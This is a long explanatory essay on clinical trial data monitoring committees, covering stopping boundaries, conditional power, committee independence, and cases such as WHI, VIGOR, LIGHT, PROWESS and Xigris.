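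The index treats a hip fracture and a death as equal, which is hard to defend medically. The planners first tried to weight each disease by how serious it was, but had trouble settling on the weights. Counting only deaths would have avoided that problem, but they thought deaths were too insensitive to the diseases the trial was about. Anderson and colleagues think the index's most important feature was that the board fixed its contents in advance, so nobody could choose the diseases to suit the results.

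By early 2000 the women on hormones were having more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but no single disease had crossed its stopping boundary. The board had the investigators tell all participants about the risks, in 2000 and again in 2001, and let the trial continue.

The breast cancer result crossed the stopping boundary in the tenth analysis, in April 2002, with 160 cases on hormones and 116 on placebo. Its z-score was −3.19, and the index was −1.62. The board wasn't due to meet for eight weeks, so the statisticians reran the analysis with two more months of data. The breast cancer z-score shrank to −2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial, and the NHLBI director, who was at the meeting, accepted.

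### How people read the hormone result

The published paper, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), reported a 26% higher rate of breast cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 59% higher. Adjusted for repeated looks at the data, the interval ran from 17% lower to 92% higher. Many readers didn't see this as proof. Relias Media's *WHI Trial Arm With E/P Finds An Increase In Breast Cancer* described the increase as "trending toward, although not achieving, statistical significance", and critics asked why the board had stopped a huge trial for it.

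The board and the paper had used different tests. The planners expected any effect on cancer to take years, so the board's test gave little weight to cases soon after a woman joined and gradually increased it, reaching full weight after ten years. The paper counted all cases equally to keep the results simple. With equal weights, the z in the tenth analysis was −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary of −2.32. Anderson and colleagues, who worked on the trial, concede that showing the planned test alongside the simpler one might have prevented some of the doubt.

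The weighted test is the better one to rely on, because the planners chose it before they had any results, and the excess did appear only after about four years. Still, if the decision to stop depends on the weighting, the evidence about breast cancer isn't overwhelming.

Readers also argued about how large the risks were. The 26% increase amounted to 8 more cases a year among 10,000 women. Each year, 19 more women per 10,000 had one of the events in the index. Total deaths hardly differed, with 231 on hormones and 218 on placebo. Critics complained that percentages made small risks sound alarming. Anderson and colleagues reply that the critics didn't make the same complaint about the benefits, where a 34% fall in hip fractures meant 5 fewer cases.

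The strongest reason to stop may have been the heart disease result. The treatment was meant to prevent heart disease in healthy people, but after five years the women taking it had 29% more. A modest cancer risk might have been acceptable in exchange for a large heart benefit, but there was no sign of one.

The decision was harder in a parallel trial of estrogen alone. By late 2003 there had been 144 strokes on estrogen and 106 on placebo, a difference close to the boundary for harm. But the estrogen group had 28 fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, 31 fewer breast cancers. The global index was the same in both arms, at 623 women each. The board couldn't agree on a recommendation, so NHLBI convened a separate committee and stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of any heart benefit.

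A board that had seen only the strokes might have thought the decision was easy, which is why FDA wants members to see the benefits too. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* (2025) reports that many committees receive benefit data only if they ask for it. Cytel, which sells statistical services to trials, points out that the sponsor can infer from such a request that the committee has found a safety problem. The simple solution is to put benefit data in every report.

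### Conditional power

After CAST dropped encainide and flecainide, it continued with moricizine, and investigators also randomised patients during the two-week opening phase. By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in that phase, a difference that did not cross the boundary for harm. The board estimated that the main trial had less than a 30% chance of showing a benefit, and decided to wait three months. By July the deaths had reached 15 on moricizine and remained at 3 on placebo. The estimated chance of showing a benefit had fallen below 10%, and the board stopped the trial.

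The chance the board was estimating is called conditional power. It is the probability that a trial will end in a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. The calculation uses the quantity B = z√t from the previous section, where t is the information fraction:

1. Start from B, the progress so far.
2. Add the progress expected in the rest of the trial, θ(1 − t). Here θ is the z value that the whole trial would reach on average, if the assumption about the drug is right.
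3. Find the chance that the total ends above 1.96, allowing for random variation with variance 1 − t.

This gives

CP = Φ( (B + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) ).

Suppose a trial has collected half its information, and z is 0.5. Then B is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.35. If the sponsor planned the trial for 90% power, θ under the planned effect is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24, because a z that averages 3.24 ends above 1.96 nine times in ten. If the current trend continues instead, θ is B/t, or 0.71. The results are very different:

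| Assumption about the rest of the trial | θ | Expected final z | Conditional power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug works as well as planned | 3.24 | 1.97 | 51% |
| The current trend continues | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4% |
| The drug does nothing | 0 | 0.35 | 1% |

In the invented trial that ends after 360 deaths, a z of 0.5 at halfway is a lead of about 7 deaths, and the drug needs a lead of about 37 at the end to succeed. If the planned effect holds for the second half, it would add about 30 to the lead, giving the drug a roughly 50% chance of success. The current trend would add only about 7. A committee that stops trials when the chance of success is below 20% would therefore continue under the first assumption and stop under the second, on the same data.

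Neither assumption is very satisfying. If the drug worked as planned, z would average 2.3 at halfway and would be 0.5 or lower only about 4% of the time, so the 51% assumes an effect that the data already make doubtful. The current trend is a noisy estimate because it comes from only half a trial.

Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, recommend assuming the planned effect in the main calculation, because assuming the current trend makes a trial more likely to miss a drug that works. In a trial planned for 90% power, stopping whenever conditional power under the current trend falls below 20% reduces the actual power to 69% with six looks. Under the planned effect, the same rule leaves at least 87.5%, even if the committee watches continuously. However, assuming the planned effect keeps ineffective drugs in trials longer. *A retrospective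 analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that the current trend identified treatments with no effect sooner, but fluctuated widely when the treatment did work.

The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 shows how this can go wrong. It compared the drug nintedanib with placebo, on top of standard chemotherapy. Its guideline assumed the current trend would continue and set a 20% threshold for conditional power. In March 2011, with 48.5% of the information collected, conditional power was 10%, and the board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. When researchers analysed the completed data in 2012, the drug had significantly delayed the cancer's progression (p = 0.0435). Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power would have been 62% under the planned effect. Another problem was that the interim analysis used the treating doctors' judgement of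 when a cancer had progressed, while the final one used a central review.

A third approach, reverse conditional power, doesn't require guessing the effect. It is the chance that a trial which ends only just significant would have looked this bad at the same stage. In the example with z at 0.5, it is about 10%. Ortega-Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5% or less, so the trial would continue. A Bayesian who starts from a flat prior and averages conditional power over the plausible effects gets the same 10%.

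A conditional power figure means little without the assumption used to calculate it, and published reports often omit that assumption. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* found 11 trials that gave a figure for conditional power, only two of which reported the assumption.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule can't raise a trial's false positive rate, since a trial that stops for futility doesn't declare a benefit. It lowers the rate, because some of the trials it stops are of useless drugs that would otherwise have appeared to work by chance. Sponsors can be tempted to offset this reduction by making the test for benefit easier to pass. Whether they may do so depends on whether the committee has to follow the futility rule.

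Suppose a trial tests for benefit once, at the end, and has a rule to stop for futility if z is below 1 at halfway. If the final threshold stays at 1.96, the rule reduces the one-sided false positive rate from 2.5% to about 2.0%, and power from 90% to about 85%. The rule is non-binding because the committee can ignore it without raising the false positive rate above 2.5%.

With a binding rule, the statistician lowers the final threshold to about 1.85, which brings the false positive rate back up to 2.5% and recovers some of the power. But the rate stays at 2.5% only if the committee always stops when the rule's condition is met. If the committee always ignored the rule, the rate would be 3.2%. For this reason, Ortega-Villa and colleagues advise against lowering the threshold, and *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) reports that regulators generally steer sponsors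 towards non-binding rules.

Committees have good reasons to continue a trial that is likely to fail. If enrolment is complete, most of the money is already spent, and the remaining follow-up may reveal something about safety. A negative result can also be useful. If doctors already use a treatment widely, a completed trial showing that it doesn't work could change what they do, while one stopped halfway might not.

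The answer depends partly on why the trial is failing. In a trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 outpatients, only 5 of the 558 patients who started treatment had any of the events being counted. The researchers had expected 4% to 8% of patients to have one without blood thinners. The trial stopped because it would never have had enough events to reach a conclusion about the drugs.

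## Independence: who pays, who sees the data and who decides

Stopping rules leave much to a monitoring committee's judgement, so it matters who the members are and what they stand to gain. Guidance on trials asks for an "independent" committee, meaning that members should have no financial stake in the result, keep the interim results from the sponsor, and not have made up their minds about the treatment beforehand. A member can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A professor with no shares in the company may have spent her career promoting the treatment, and a member with no money or reputation at stake may still accidentally reveal an interim result.

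### What the rules require

FDA's guidance of 2006, its 2024 draft and CTTI's recommendations agree on most of this, but differ in how strict they are.

| | FDA, 2006 | FDA, 2024 draft | CTTI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | No ongoing financial tie to the sponsor, apart from pay for committee work | The same, and no tie to the sponsor's direct competitors | Members report their ties at every meeting; disclosure is enough for minor ones |
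| Information | In general, only the members and their statistician see results by arm | The same, and results labelled only A and B count as unblinded | Little contact with the sponsor outside open sessions |
| Prior commitment | People with strong views on the treatment "may" be a poor choice | Such people are "usually not appropriate" | No separate rule on opinions |

Under these rules, the sponsor still appoints the monitoring committee's members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee, and often chooses the chair. It also defines the members' task and pays them. For this reason, FDA conceded in 2006 that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the sponsor, and described independence as a matter of degree. The 2024 draft's section on independence omits this admission, although sponsors still appoint and pay committees in the same way.

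CTTI gives past service on a committee for the same sponsor as an example of a minor tie. That seems right for service on one committee several years ago. But someone who regularly earns fees from one company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and disclosure doesn't remove that reason.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, defines independence more strictly. Committee members should be "completely uninvolved in the running of the trial", and nobody involved in it should be able to influence them unfairly, even indirectly. Taken literally, this would be hard to reconcile with a sponsor-appointed committee. The guideline also notes that 29% of the protocols that ethics boards in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003 reported using a monitoring committee.

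### Money: the VIGOR trial

Merck ran the VIGOR trial in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to find out whether its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was gentler on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems but more heart attacks. The full count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, though the trial's paper, published in November 2000, included only 17 of the 20.

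The monitoring board had seen signs of trouble a year earlier. National Public Radio (NPR) reported in 2006 that by November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The two groups were about the same size, so by the rough formula z was about 3.5. That would have crossed the threshold that the Women's Health Initiative used for an unexpected harm at its tenth look. The board members thought the trend disconcerting but the numbers small, and they let the trial continue. They did so again in December, when the risk on rofecoxib was still about double that on naproxen.

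Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the board asked for a closer look at the heart problems and set a cut-off date for collecting data on them. The three missing heart attacks came after that date. The trial went on counting stomach problems for about another month, so it measured the drug's main benefit for longer than its main harm.

NPR also reported that the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. He replied that he had exercised independent medical judgement throughout and, as far as he knew, had followed the applicable rules. A letter responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a critical article in the medical journal *BMJ*, also defended him. It described the board as outside rheumatologists and gastroenterologists plus a biostatistician, "a fitting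 line-up" for a study of stomach problems in arthritis patients.

The members had reasonable grounds to hesitate. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the results could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial's published report favoured the second explanation, although critics pointed out that there was little evidence for it. These reports don't show that the shares influenced anyone, but nobody outside the board can rule it out. A sponsor can avoid the question by choosing a chair who doesn't own its stock. Both versions of FDA's guidance would have advised against this appointment.

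The board's mix of expertise may have been a bigger problem than the shares. The letter lists no cardiologist, though the board's hardest question was about the heart.

There was also a limit to what the board could have achieved. If it had stopped VIGOR in December 1999, the trial would have ended about three months early. The FDA had the results from June 2000, but rofecoxib's label didn't change until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. *Failing the Public Health* says more than 80 million people had taken it by then.

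Another rofecoxib trial, protocol 078, had no monitoring board, as Merck revealed when FDA asked about safety in December 2001. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits against Merck to study its trials of the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. One analysis found a death rate about three times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77), but neither FDA nor the public received it promptly. The report that Merck sent FDA in July 2001 used an "on-treatment" method, which leaves out most deaths among people who have stopped taking the drug. It showed a much less alarming difference, with 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. Even a board with an imperfect chair would have given someone outside the company the full count of deaths.

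### Information: the LIGHT trial

Keeping results from the sponsor is harder when a regulator needs them before the trial ends. The LIGHT trial tested whether naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug, increased the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. About 9,000 overweight or obese people with risk factors for heart disease took the drug or a placebo, and the trial was planned to run until 378 of them had one of these events. The FDA agreed to consider approving the drug after about a quarter of the events if the data ruled out a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue, with its interim results kept secret, to test whether the drug raised the risk by as much as 40%.

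*Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, 2018) describes a drug trial sponsored by Orexigen. Results from the first quarter of the trial were very good, and the monitoring committee recommended giving them to FDA and to a small team at Orexigen that had agreed to keep them confidential. FDA approved the drug but was concerned to learn that more than 100 people, including the company's directors, had seen the results.

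The committee reviewed the data again sixteen months after its first analysis. The benefit had disappeared in the newer data, so the members recommended continuing the trial and keeping the results confidential. On the same day, Orexigen published the results of the first analysis in a filing to the US financial regulator about a patent that claimed the drug improved cardiovascular outcomes.

| Period | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
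| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter, to November 2013 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| November 2013 to March 2015 | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| Whole trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

A hazard ratio of 0.59 means that events occurred on the drug at 59% of the placebo rate. Outside the first quarter, there were 84 events on the drug and 65 on placebo. Statistically, this reversal shouldn't have surprised anyone, because the z-score for the first quarter was about 2.5, and an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary would have required about 4.3 at that stage to claim a benefit.

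After the filing, the trial's steering committee recommended ending the trial, and Orexigen agreed. The trial finished with 243 events, 64% of the number planned, and its irregular conduct made it unreliable for ruling out a 40% increase in risk. The FDA wanted a new trial to answer the question. Fleming and colleagues point out that securities law hadn't required the company to publish anything.

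The committee in LIGHT did nothing wrong, but its independence couldn't protect the trial once the sponsor had the numbers, because only the sponsor's promise kept them secret. According to FDA's 2006 guidance, one advantage of an independent committee is that a sponsor that hasn't seen the results can't get into trouble with securities regulators over them. LIGHT illustrates why a company might want to be kept from seeing them.

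Sponsors also have ordinary business reasons to want interim results, such as deciding whether to build a factory or start the next trial. FDA advises them not to ask for these results. If a sponsor has a compelling need, FDA suggests that it submit written questions, preferably ones that can be answered yes or no, and that the few employees who see the answers take no further part in running the trial.

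Even results for both arms combined can suggest whether a drug works. Fleming and colleagues imagine a trial in advanced cancer where past experience suggests that 15% of the control arm will survive two years. If the arms are the same size and 25% of all patients survive that long, anyone can work out that survival on the new drug should be about 35%. If only 10% of all patients survive, the drug seems to be doing harm. Either guess could be wrong, because the control arm may not match past experience, but investigators and investors might act on it anyway. Fleming and colleagues would therefore give combined results only to people who need them for a specific job, such as checking that the trial is large enough.

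### The statistician who prepares the results

Traditionally, the statistician who designed the trial and helped run it also prepared the committee's reports, since nobody else knew the trial as well. FDA accepts that this mostly worked, but sees a problem when the trial's managers consider changing its size or endpoint. The statistician is then the only person in the discussion who knows which option would make the drug look better. Keeping quiet doesn't fully solve this, because colleagues may infer something from the silence.

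An independent statistician avoids this problem. Alternatively, the trial's own statistician can prepare the reports but give up any role in managing the trial once the interim analyses start. Both options have drawbacks. An outsider may not know the trial well enough to notice something odd, and FDA concedes that an outsider on contract to the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

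To reduce the knowledge gap, CTTI recommends that the independent statisticians receive data on a regular schedule, not just before meetings. It also recommends that the lead statistician attend every meeting and be able to run any extra analyses the members request.

Committee members can also catch errors in the report if they can see all the data. Fleming and colleagues mention two trials in which someone had swapped the treatment codes, so that the drug's results appeared under the control arm and the control's results under the drug arm. Both committees caught the error because the pattern of side effects and benefits made no sense. A committee that received only safety data, or only arms labelled A and B, would have been less likely to notice.

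### Candour: the AstraZeneca letter

A committee with no commitment to a particular result should be willing to object when the sponsor presents the data too favourably. One such objection became public in March 2021, after AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial run mainly in the United States. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the figure was based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants.

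The trial's monitoring board wrote to AstraZeneca and two US government agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), published the complaint within a day and, as Gale (2021) reported, urged the company to review the data with the board. The *New York Times* obtained the letter. According to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74% on the data then available. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called the letter "a rather harsh note", as quoted by IFLScience.

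AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) quotes the company as saying that a preliminary look at the main analysis gave consistent results. Two days later, the company announced a result of 76% from the main analysis, based on 190 cases. The paper published that September gave 74%.

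Both sides could claim some support from these numbers. The final figure was lower than the one announced, as the board had expected, but 76% was above the board's range, and with 141 cases chance alone could easily shift an estimate by five points. No doctor would have treated the vaccine differently at 74% than at 79%. The board objected to the choice of data, because the company had newer results but publicised older, more favourable ones. It is less clear whether that justified a public row in the middle of a pandemic, because some people probably heard only that something was wrong with the vaccine.

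The members could raise their objection outside the company because the government was supporting the trial and they had agencies to write to. In an ordinary commercial trial, a committee that objects to a company's announcement reports to that same company. CTTI expects committees to contact regulators directly only in rare cases, and wants the committee and the sponsor to agree on the procedure in advance.

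### Contracts and indemnity

Speaking out can also expose committee members to a lawsuit. They usually sign confidentiality agreements that last long after the trial ends, so publicly correcting a sponsor's account of the results may be a breach of contract. Fleming and colleagues write that committee members in both commercial and public trials have faced this situation. They suggest taking such disputes to a mediator, who might be selected by a body such as the National Academy of Medicine or an industry association. The mediator would give an opinion on what the public should be told. Sponsors would have to agree to mediation, and Fleming and colleagues hope that concern for their scientific reputation would persuade sponsors to do so.

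The contracts often suit the sponsor. Companies frequently send committee members their standard agreement for outsourced work, which treats the member as a supplier. Fleming and colleagues prefer an "independent scientist agreement" that covers the committee's purpose, confidentiality, ownership of data and methods, the fee, and indemnity.

Indemnity is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and damages if others sue them over their work. Committee members need it because a patient harmed in a trial, or an investor who lost money when it stopped, might blame them. They aren't the sponsor's employees, so its insurance doesn't normally cover them, and many universities regard committee work for industry as a private activity. Sponsors are increasingly willing to provide indemnity, but often only when a member asks.

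Some contracts withdraw a member's indemnity if the member was negligent, which is fairly easy to allege. Fleming and colleagues would withdraw it only if a court found gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. They also think members should never have to indemnify the sponsor. In NIH-funded trials, federal law prevents the government from indemnifying people who don't work for it, so members have to find cover elsewhere, for instance through their own institution.

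Even the model wording that Fleming and colleagues recommend covers only claims by third parties and excludes claims by the sponsor. A member would be protected if a patient sued over a decision to continue the trial, but not if the sponsor sued over a public statement that its press release was misleading. This exception seems wrong for a committee that may have to oppose the organisation paying it.

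Members may also be unsure whether speaking out is part of the job. For *Ethical Issues Faced by Data Monitoring Committees*, Shah, Ibrahim and colleagues interviewed 22 members, including statisticians, doctors and ethicists. Together, the members identified 19 distinct duties, but they rarely mentioned some of the ethical ones. Some members described strong distress over difficult decisions. The sample is small and the researchers found some members through personal recommendations, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

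### The committee recommends and the sponsor decides

Even a committee that is independent in every sense can only advise. Frank Rockhold, a biostatistician at Duke University, said in his 2016 talk *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* that sponsors usually take the advice.

A sponsor that continued a trial after the committee advised stopping it for harm would have to explain itself to ethics boards and regulators, and perhaps later to a jury. US rules also require the sponsor to investigate if the committee recommends a change because serious side effects are more common on the drug. If the sponsor finds a reasonable possibility that the drug is causing a serious and unexpected side effect, it must report this to FDA and to the investigators. This safeguard is weak because the sponsor makes that judgement itself, so FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, whether or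 not the rules require it.

Companies sometimes reject their monitoring committee's advice. Orexigen ignored its committee's advice on confidentiality the day it received it. In February 2017, the committee for a trial of rocapuldencel-T, a kidney cancer treatment made from patients' own cells, recommended stopping for futility. The company, Argos Therapeutics, discussed the data with FDA and decided to continue, arguing that longer follow-up might reveal a delayed benefit. The committee was right. Patients who received the treatment with standard therapy lived a median of 27.7 months, compared with 32.4 months for those on standard therapy alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gave no sign of a benefit.

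The company had some reason to continue, since LUME-Lung 2 had stopped enrolling for futility and later produced a significant result. But the company also had a great deal at stake in one product, and it was the one deciding whether to give that product another chance.

Sponsors can also stop a trial that no committee wants to stop. CONVINCE compared verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older types of treatment in 16,602 people. The sponsor closed it about two years early for commercial reasons, before anyone had unblinded the results. By then there had been 364 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs. The totals were nearly identical, but there were too few events to establish that the treatments were equivalent. In a 2003 editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie called such decisions a broken pact with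 researchers and patients. Participants had accepted the trial's risks and inconvenience because it would answer a medical question, but the sponsor chose not to fund it long enough to do so.

A monitoring committee can advise a sponsor to continue a trial, but it can't pay for the trial, and a company can't reasonably be made to fund every study to the end whatever happens to its finances. Stopping a trial needs no funding from the committee, so a committee could have a binding power to stop a trial without also having the power to keep one going.

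### Whether strict independence excludes the experts

The usual objection to strict independence rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Leading researchers in a field have generally worked with the companies in it, and FDA warns in both versions of its guidance that too rigid a definition of independence may rule them out. When FDA published its first draft in 2001, Applied Clinical Trials reported that many researchers found it overly prescriptive, particularly for academic centres. Rockhold puts the choice on one slide as "Independence vs Ignorance vs Informed". He plainly knows a lot about monitoring trials, and he discloses research funding, fees or shares from eight drug companies. FDA's draft would keep someone with current ties like these off committees for any of the eight and for many of their competitors.

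VIGOR partly supports this objection, since its board might have done better with more knowledge of heart disease. But it should have been possible to find a cardiologist who didn't own Merck stock. For common diseases there are usually enough specialists, and an expert with a conflict of interest can still advise without voting. FDA suggests letting such people answer questions in the open session. CTTI also encourages committees to include a member who has never served before, which gradually increases the number of people with experience.

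Independent members are harder to find for trials of rare disease treatments. If only a dozen doctors in the world treat a condition, most of them may have worked with the one company developing a drug for it. The sponsor then has to choose between a member with a past tie and one who doesn't understand the disease, and it seems better to choose the first and disclose the tie. A current stake in the product is harder to excuse, because the member can usually sell the shares.

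Prior opinions are harder to exclude than financial interests. Most experts have a view on a treatment by the time it reaches a large trial, and a rule against prior beliefs would have left few cardiologists to serve on the CAST board. The better protection is for members to agree, before they see any data, on what results would change their minds. The CAST board did this when it set a boundary for harm that it didn't expect to need.

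## Documented wrong calls

A wrong call here means a decision that a committee's members should have made differently given what they knew, or could have found out in the time they had. A committee with independent members, a sensible boundary and honest data can still make a decision that turns out badly without making a wrong call. For example, if a drug does nothing but z crosses a strict threshold anyway, a committee may stop the trial for benefit. The design allowed for rare false positives like this, and the members had no way of knowing that this was one.

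Outsiders tend to judge a board's decision by its outcome, since that is usually all they learn. The trial methodologist Steven Goodman, interviewed for I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), said it is easy to second-guess a board afterwards and described the board's work as "reading the tea leaves as the signals slowly evolve".

Most wrong calls amount to either a false go or a false stop:

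| Decision | What would make it wrong | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop for benefit | The treatment works much less well than it seemed | A false go: doctors adopt it |
| Stop for harm | The treatment is safe enough to use | A false stop: patients lose it |
| Stop for futility | The treatment works | A false stop: patients lose it |
| Continue | The evidence was already good enough to stop | Participants go on getting the worse treatment |

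Wrongly stopping a trial for benefit counts as a false go because it lets the treatment through. Most of the evidence concerns this mistake.

### Why an early stop overstates the benefit

A boundary makes the committee wait for a large difference, so a trial that stops early for benefit must have shown one. In the invented trial that ends after 360 deaths, these are the smallest reductions in deaths that would let the committee stop, or let the sponsor claim success at the last look:

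| Deaths so far | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 71% | 47% |
| 144 | 43% | 34% |
| 216 | 31% | 29% |
| 288 | 24% | 25% |
| 360 | 20% | 23% |

If the drug really cuts deaths by 20%, the O'Brien-Fleming rule lets the committee stop at the second look only if chance has inflated the apparent reduction to at least 43%. Doctors then read the inflated figure. A strict boundary makes early stops rarer, but it also makes the exaggeration larger in the trials that do stop early.

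An early result can mislead even when it isn't due to chance. *Cautionary tales of survival analysis*, which reanalyses a European breast cancer trial, warns that a treatment's effect may change over time, so a real early difference may not last.

### The comparison of 91 stopped trials with 424 others

In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how much trials stopped early for benefit exaggerate treatment effects. They collected 91 such trials and 424 that had addressed the same questions without stopping early. Reviewers who had not seen the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

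Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with a treatment divided by the risk without it. Across 63 medical questions, the relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the other trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would on average have found a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

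The ratio depended heavily on how many deaths or other outcome events the stopped trial had recorded:

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

A trial of the heart drug bisoprolol in surgical patients belongs to the first group. According to slides from a Cochrane meeting, it stopped after 112 of a planned 266 patients, when 2 of 59 patients on the drug and 18 of 53 in the control group had died or had a heart attack, a 90% reduction based on 20 events in total. The trial had a planned interim analysis and crossed its O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundary. A later trial of a similar drug in 496 patients recorded 19 events on the drug and 22 on placebo.

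Stopping rules didn't seem to help much in general. After Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, trials with a rule exaggerated the treatment effect about as much as trials without one. They therefore want rules that require a large number of events before a committee may consider stopping. However, almost a quarter of the 91 trials had no planned stopping rule, so the average includes some stops that no competent committee would defend.

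### Whether the comparison is fair

Several statisticians thought the comparison was misleading, and *JAMA* printed their letters together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor objected that Bassler and colleagues had sorted the trials by their results. They said this was like running a trial, assigning the patients who did well to the treatment group afterwards, and announcing that the treatment works.

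In an invented example, ten teams run the same trial of a drug that cuts deaths by 20%. By chance, two see a 40% reduction at an interim look and stop. The other eight finish with an average reduction of 15%. The ten results average to the correct 20%, but the ratio of relative risks between the stopped trials and the others is 0.60 divided by 0.85, or 0.71, the same as Bassler and colleagues found. Random variation and ordinary stopping rules could therefore produce their figure without anyone making a mistake.

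Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure, so it makes little sense to call a subset of its results biased. They thought the real danger was implausibly large effects, which can occur in any small trial. Leaving stopped trials out of a summary of the evidence would bias it in the other direction.

Freidlin and Korn (2009), in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, argued that trials stopped early should be compared with other successful trials, because those also had to reach significance. With a single analysis after 360 deaths, the invented trial needs an observed reduction of about 19% to reach significance. If the drug's true effect is a 15% reduction, every successful trial overstates it, including those that ran to the end. In their simulations, stopping with at least half the information made a negligible difference to the estimate,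 and only very early stops inflated it much more than a completed trial would.

Korn and Freidlin also questioned the matching. In a letter with Margaret Mooney, they looked at trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that had seemed much more effective in stopped trials than in the three trials used for comparison. The stopped trials had tested the drug after surgery to remove the tumour, but two of the comparison trials were in women whose cancer had already spread. The one comparable trial found a benefit at least as large as that in the stopped trials.

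Bassler's group replied that simulations assume well-run trials, while real trials are often run worse. They had also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and the ratio was still 0.85, or 0.75 for cancer trials alone. They suspected that an apparent success discourages other teams from testing the treatment, so the result is never corrected.

The critics are right that 0.71 doesn't measure harm done by monitoring, though two of them, the Berrys, had a business interest in saying so because they part-owned a company that designs adaptive trials. The other side is right that a doctor with only one stopped trial to go on will probably expect too much of the treatment, whatever the average over all trials.

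An inflated estimate doesn't make stopping early a wrong call, though. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming pointed out that statisticians can correct the estimate afterwards, and thought it would be seriously unethical to keep giving patients an inferior treatment for a deadly disease just to measure the difference more precisely. Collecting data on long-term safety is a better reason to continue, provided that continuing doesn't put participants at risk of death or permanent damage.

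### Xigris

The sepsis drug Xigris became a standard warning about stopping a trial early. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. By the late 1990s companies had tried many drugs against it, and nearly all had failed. Eli Lilly's candidate, later sold as Xigris, was drotrecogin alfa, a copy of a natural protein that limits clotting. Lilly planned to test it against placebo in 2,280 patients in the PROWESS trial, with interim looks after 760 and 1,520 patients using O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundaries.

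The results crossed the boundary at the second look, and the trial stopped. Gordon Bernard and colleagues published them in 2001. Within 28 days, 210 of 850 patients on the drug (24.7%) and 259 of 840 on placebo (30.8%) had died, a difference with a z-score of about 2.8. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo.

FDA's outside advisers split ten to ten on whether to approve Lilly's drug Xigris. One of their concerns was that Lilly had changed the trial's entry criteria and the drug's manufacture after the first 720 patients. Before the change, about 28% of patients died on the drug and 30% on placebo. Afterwards, the figures were about 22% and 31%, so nearly all the benefit came from patients enrolled after the change. FDA approved Xigris in November 2001, but only for patients at high risk of death.

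Lilly next tested Xigris in patients at lower risk, and that trial stopped for futility with slightly more deaths on the drug than on placebo. European regulators then asked for another placebo trial in very sick patients. In that trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, 26.4% of patients on Xigris died, compared with 24.2% on placebo. Lilly withdrew the drug in October 2011, after ten years on the market, and Marco Ranieri and colleagues published the trial's results in 2012.

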